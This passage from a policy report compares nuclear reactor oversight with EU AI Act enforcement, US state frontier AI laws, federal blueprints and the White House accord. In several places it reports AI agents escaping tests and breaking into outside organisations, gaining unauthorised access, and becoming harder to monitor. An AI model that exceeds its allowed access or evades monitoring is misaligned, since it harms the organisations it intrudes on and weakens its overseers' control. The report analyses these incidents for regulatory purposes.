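| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate | Require changes, restrict sales, or order withdrawal or recall |
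| Fine (Article 101) | A breach of the rules, including a misleading answer or refused access | Impose a fine |

The scientific panel consists of independent experts, most of them academics. The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, which must include the reasons and relevant facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert allows the Commission to act but does not require it to.

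An information request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under the official text of *Article 91* (European Commission), the company "shall supply the information requested". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer.

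The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Detailed rules covering matters such as technical access and the choice of experts entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

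The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first finding the developer's answers insufficient. A bad result at one step also does not automatically trigger the next. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" measures "where necessary and appropriate".

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. To require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission first needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition, so on the wording alone, the harshest measure is easier to impose.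 A court would probably still demand strong evidence for a recall, because the measure has to be necessary and appropriate.

During talks with the AI Office, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has "no further grounds for action". This lets the Commission close its case as soon as it accepts the commitments, which the NRC cannot do with a plant in Column 4. It would be safer to close the case only after checking that the developer has kept them.

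Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. One with €200 million could owe up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, so the maximum is a larger share of turnover for small developers. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach, but it has no scale for gravity like the NRC's colours.

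### The reactor scheme and the EU rules compared

| Part | Reactor scheme | EU rules | Status in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported indicators | Every plant reports the same figures each quarter | Developers report on each model before release and on serious incidents | Partial |
| Thresholds | The NRC sets the lines between colours | The law sets a computation threshold for coverage; developers write their own risk tiers | Partial |
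| Rated findings | A written procedure gives each finding a colour | No common scale | Absent |
| Published responses | A table links results to responses | The Act lists the possible responses but does not link them to results | Partial |
| Public results | Anyone can look up a plant's colours | A list of covered models, but no ratings of developers | Absent |

The EU is closest to the NRC in its legal powers. It can demand documents, examine source code and take a product off the market. Most of what it lacks is the routine part of the reactor scheme, which produces comparable results during normal operation.

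Larkfield, the invented developer that went from Column 1 to Column 4 in a year, would have faced less oversight under the European Union's rules. It would not have had to report its missed thefts, unmonitored agents or late safety reviews to the AI Office in the quarter when each occurred. Only the escape of its test agents might have required a prompt report, and the Commission could then have asked questions, evaluated the model or done nothing.

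### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents AI developers in the EU and saw the process firsthand.

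One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies do not have to answer a simple request about some other AI products, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to answer.

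The Commission then took a sharper public tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and how far people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face intrusion. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), relying on Euronews, wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered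 them insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies questions about the incidents. That was 113 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and 96 days after the Commission gained its powers. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

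Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon why more questions were necessary. She said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

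Her complaint is a good argument for regular indicators. An incident report describes one event, so a regulator that receives only these reports cannot tell how common such events are. A quarterly count of incidents, with the number of hours agents ran, would have given the Commission the answer to its first question before it asked. It would not have revealed incidents the developers had missed.

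By early December 2026, no fine, required measure or Article 92 evaluation had become public. In November, the Commission was still studying the first set of answers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but by the time the Commission finishes its review, the companies may have replaced the models it asked about.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test inside OpenAI, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover internal tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". If an escaped model was still unreleased, its developer could argue that the Commission has no authority over the incident.

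The Commission could point out in reply that Article 55 includes risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. It could also point out that the exemption does not cover tests of a model already on the market. Finally, the Commission considers that some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, such as uses essential for providing a product to others or uses that affect people's rights in the EU. A cybersecurity test does not obviously fit that description, though, and a court may have to decide.

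### Flexibility and its critics

The Commission favors flexibility mainly because the technology keeps changing. It explains that the models that pose systemic risk may differ from year to year as the state of the art advances and society adapts to more capable models. The code is also voluntary so that developers can use a different method if it meets the same duties. The Commission prefers to begin enforcement gently. Virkkunen said that its first actions are always requests for information, though it can also open investigations. Such requests are close to the bottom of the enforcement pyramid.

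In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the Commission to follow the information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Uuk reported the letter in a newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

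The AI Office needs staff to check claims. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even a published response table would be of limited use without enough staff to carry out the responses.

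Some in the industry think the rules already go too far. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, because a developer cannot know in advance whether the AI Office will accept its tiers or how the office will react to a bad result. Fixed tiers and a published table would reduce that uncertainty, but developers might object to them even more than to the current rules.

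Virkkunen has suggested that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If this were a rule, it would punish candour, because a developer that tested thoroughly and described the danger plainly would have to withhold its model, while one that tested less could sell. The code's approach is better because it allows a company to release a dangerous model if the safeguards are strong enough.

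The case for flexibility is strong for the tests and the list of covered models, since both go out of date. It is weaker for the Commission's own responses, because a promise to evaluate a model after a serious escape would not go out of date when the next model arrived.

### What guidance could add, and what would need new law

The NRC's action matrix is in a staff manual, not in an act of Congress. The European Commission could likewise add much of what is missing without changing the AI Act.

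| Missing part | Guidance or a revised code | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Common indicators | Standard definitions and figures in signatories' reports | Compulsory quarterly figures from every developer |
| Common thresholds | Minimum tiers for each risk in the code | Tiers that bind companies outside the code |
| Rated findings | A published scale for the AI Office's own use | Penalties tied to each level of the scale |
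| Response table | Default responses, with deadlines for the Commission | Restrictions that apply without a decision |
| Inspectors | Voluntary agreements to host evaluators | A right to station staff at a developer |
| Coverage of testing | Guidelines on which internal uses count | An explicit duty for models still in development |

The division is not exact. The Commission can demand any information it needs to check compliance, so it could ask every developer for the same figures each quarter, including those that have not signed the code. A developer might challenge a permanent routine, because Article 91 reads more like a power to request information on particular questions. Signatories could also leave the code if it became too demanding, which limits how strict the minimum tiers can be.

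Before a meeting of EU leaders in November 2026, Finland and Estonia called for further EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary asked for national contact points in case a developer loses control of a model, and for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. The Commission could recruit the evaluators under Article 92, which already lets it appoint outside experts.

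Automatic restrictions most clearly need new legislation, because Article 93 requires the Commission to judge that a measure is necessary and appropriate. The AI Office could still publish a policy that sets a default response. For example, it might announce that it will normally open an evaluation within 30 days if test agents escape into another company's systems, and that it will publish its reasons if it does not. European courts already expect the Commission to justify departures from its own guidelines in competition cases, so such a policy would carry some legal weight while allowing exceptions in unusual cases.

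## American state laws, federal proposals and voluntary commitments

No American regulator could publish such a policy today, because none has a general power to evaluate a frontier model and order it off the market. State frontier safety laws mainly require developers to disclose information. The federal government has an agreement with six companies, but no court can enforce it.

### What the state laws require

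California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have stricter duties. They must publish and follow a framework covering weapons capabilities, autonomous cyberattacks, crimes that a model commits by itself and loss of control. Kodama and Chen explain that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, failing to report an incident or making a false statement.

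This works like a fixed rule, except that the company writes it, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If Larkfield had promised in its framework to conduct a safety review before every launch, its two unreviewed launches could have cost it up to $2 million, but the state might have had no case if Larkfield had promised only "appropriate" reviews.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit either, so the state depends heavily on developers' reports and on employees. Staff in California who assess or manage risk can give the attorney general evidence of a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

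New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, is similar but requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers.

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The audits would help with the weakest part of SB 53, though a developer may replace its leading model several times between audits.

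California has since begun to regulate AI auditors. AB 1405, signed in September 2026 together with SB 813, requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law to register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for ten years. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors with state credentials, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

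CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". But neither of the new California laws requires a developer to hire an auditor. Developers have an incentive to hire one because an audit can reduce their legal liability for harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of a government-verified "kill switch".

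| Law | Who is covered | What they report | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Set response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers at 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Frameworks, incidents, summaries of internal risk | No required auditor | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same, in more detail | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
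| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Their qualifications and methods | A state agency registers them | Not tied to developers' results | None |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as an emerging consensus that Congress should adopt. Its list of what a national law should contain includes risk evaluations, published frameworks, annual audits, incident reports and penalties for non-compliance. No item on the list specifies a response to a particular test result or audit finding.

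### Two federal blueprints

OpenAI's blueprint would expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already tests models under voluntary agreements. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it responded.

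Organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess large developers' internal use, security, monitoring and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

ARI would cover developers that have reached 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address five risks: weapons of mass harm, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. Each framework would set thresholds, based on test results or a model's behaviour, at which the developer must act.

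Up to this point the scheme resembles California's. But in ARI's version a federal regulator sets minimum standards, and government examiners check whether each developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it, so a developer could no longer avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework.

ARI also proposes the closest American equivalent to the NRC's indicators. Every quarter, developers would report how far they had automated their own research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people review. ARI prefers these figures to companies' estimates of labour saved because examiners can audit them. A developer that corrected its own filing errors in good faith would face no penalty. But the figures cover only one of the five risks, and ARI proposes no thresholds for assigning them colour ratings like the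 NRC's.

| Question | ARI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses are covered? | Internal use and public release | Mandatory tests before public release; periodic assessments inside the company |
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, by emergency order, subject to a court | No |
| What happens if safeguards are in dispute? | Development or deployment should halt until someone resolves the dispute | The developer decides and discloses its response |
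| What happens if testers miss their deadline? | No automatic right to release | The developer may release without penalty |
| What happens to stronger state laws? | They remain | Congress overrides those on the same risks |

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for starting small, since a new agency with too few experts could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. But OpenAI's deadline rule would make public safety depend on CAISI's budget, because Congress could defeat the evaluation requirement by giving CAISI too little money to finish on time.

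CAISI's recommendations could still have some force. If a developer ignored one and the predicted harm followed, the victims would have better evidence of negligence. Both blueprints oppose giving developers blanket immunity.

The government would have struggled to stop the Hugging Face intrusion under either plan. The mandatory evaluations in OpenAI's plan would not have covered an internal test. The emergency power in ARI's plan could have covered it, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until about a week after the attack began.

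ARI would eventually let private auditors do more of the examining. Developers would pay them through a regulator-run fund, and a cap would limit the share of an auditor's revenue from any one developer. With a cap of 25%, an auditor with no other business would need at least four developers as clients, which may be difficult in an industry of about eight.

### Congress and the attempts to override state law

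The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House, would require audits, incident reports and risk frameworks, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced in July, it would also stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

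That clause followed several other attempts to limit state AI laws.

| Date | Attempt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year freeze in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband funds | The Justice Department folded its AI task force into a larger one |
| February 2026 | A White House letter opposing Utah's frontier AI bill | The bill died in the state Senate |
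| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal in late November |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is probably right, but an administration can discourage a state law without overriding it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House called Utah's bill "unfixable" after it had cleared a House committee without dissent. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's new task force, announced on 5 November, will also coordinate the department's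 civil lawsuits over AI.

The direction in Congress has changed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. If a state required a brief report within 72 hours and Congress required a fuller one within ten days, the state law would be stronger on speed and the federal law on detail.

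Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their numbers at no fewer than 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need Republican votes. State laws are therefore likely to remain the main binding rules for some time.

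### The White House accord

Trump's alternative is what he calls self-policing. On 29 September 2026 he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes. The companies promised four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems;
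2. an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

These arrangements are sensible and, unlike OpenAI's pre-release tests, cover training. But the accord is voluntary and has no common indicators or penalties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) adds that the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

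Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due on 1 February 2027. By early October, no published document had given the Force a role in enforcing the accord.

At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. The auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. If the companies adopted one set of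 standards and published the auditors' results, the accord could supply part of a graded scheme without a new law.

### Should rules attach to the developer or the model?

The NRC rates each plant separately, so a company that runs three plants can have two in Column 1 and one in Column 3. A regulator could also rate each AI model separately, but many of the failures described earlier came from how a company tested or monitored its models.

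*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for regulating the companies that develop AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider training computation an increasingly poor guide to a model's capabilities, partly because developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs. Many risks also depend on the developer's security and internal practices rather than the properties of one model. A test based on a company's spending on AI research would cover the largest developers and exempt small ones.

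ARI also expects computation thresholds to become less useful. If training became twice as efficient every year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below California's threshold.

The main danger of regulating by company size is that a small firm may build a dangerous model, perhaps by modifying one that someone else has released. ARI's definition would not cover that firm, because a developer has to meet both the computation and the spending test. A regulator would need the power to designate such a model individually, as the European Commission can.

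The draft response table puts the whole company in one column but limits a Column 5 order to particular models or activities. That division still makes sense because organisational indicators outlast any one model, and a company may sell both harmless and dangerous models.

### No licence to suspend

A reactor operator needs the NRC's permission to run a plant, so the NRC can order a shutdown without first proving that an accident is likely. An AI developer needs no such permission, so an American regulator could stop its work only under a law that covers the case, and would probably have to defend the decision in court.

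The lack of a licence matters little in the first three columns of a response table, which mainly require reports, explanations and inspections. A law giving officials access to the company would be enough for these. In Column 4, however, the developer has to agree to a binding improvement plan. Reactor operators agree to such plans knowing that the NRC could issue an order instead. If Larkfield's plan would delay a launch at a cost of $50 million, refusing would be cheaper unless California proved more than 50 violations, or New York at least 18, each at the maximum fine.

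Column 5 would be largely empty. The June order against Anthropic showed that federal officials can sometimes use export controls to halt access to a model, but Congress did not design those powers as a safety regime. ARI's emergency order would fill part of the gap. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework comes closer to a licence for each model, because auditors would have to verify safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

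Government purchasing is the easiest substitute for a licence. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If a developer earned $20 billion a year and 2% of it came from the government, losing those contracts would cost it $400 million a year, far more than any state fine. The threat would have little effect on a developer with no government customers.

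Governments can also use their purchasing power for purposes other than safety. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Fudan University. A federal court later issued an injunction against the label. A regulator that withheld contracts as a sanction should therefore publish the safety findings that would make a company ineligible.

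Liability gives every developer a reason to be careful, whoever its customers are. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage but could pay only $20 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $200 million, so it may reject a $500 million safeguard that society would want. Courts also award little or nothing for a near miss, which could count as Red in a response table.

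Insurance could make developers pay some of that cost sooner. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry liability insurance, and Congress could require the same of frontier developers. Insurers might charge more for a company in Column 3 or refuse to cover one in Column 4. But they would have as much trouble estimating the risk as a regulator would, and might exclude the worst disasters from their policies. If cover were compulsory, refusing it would have much the same effect as suspending a licence, but a private company would make the decision.
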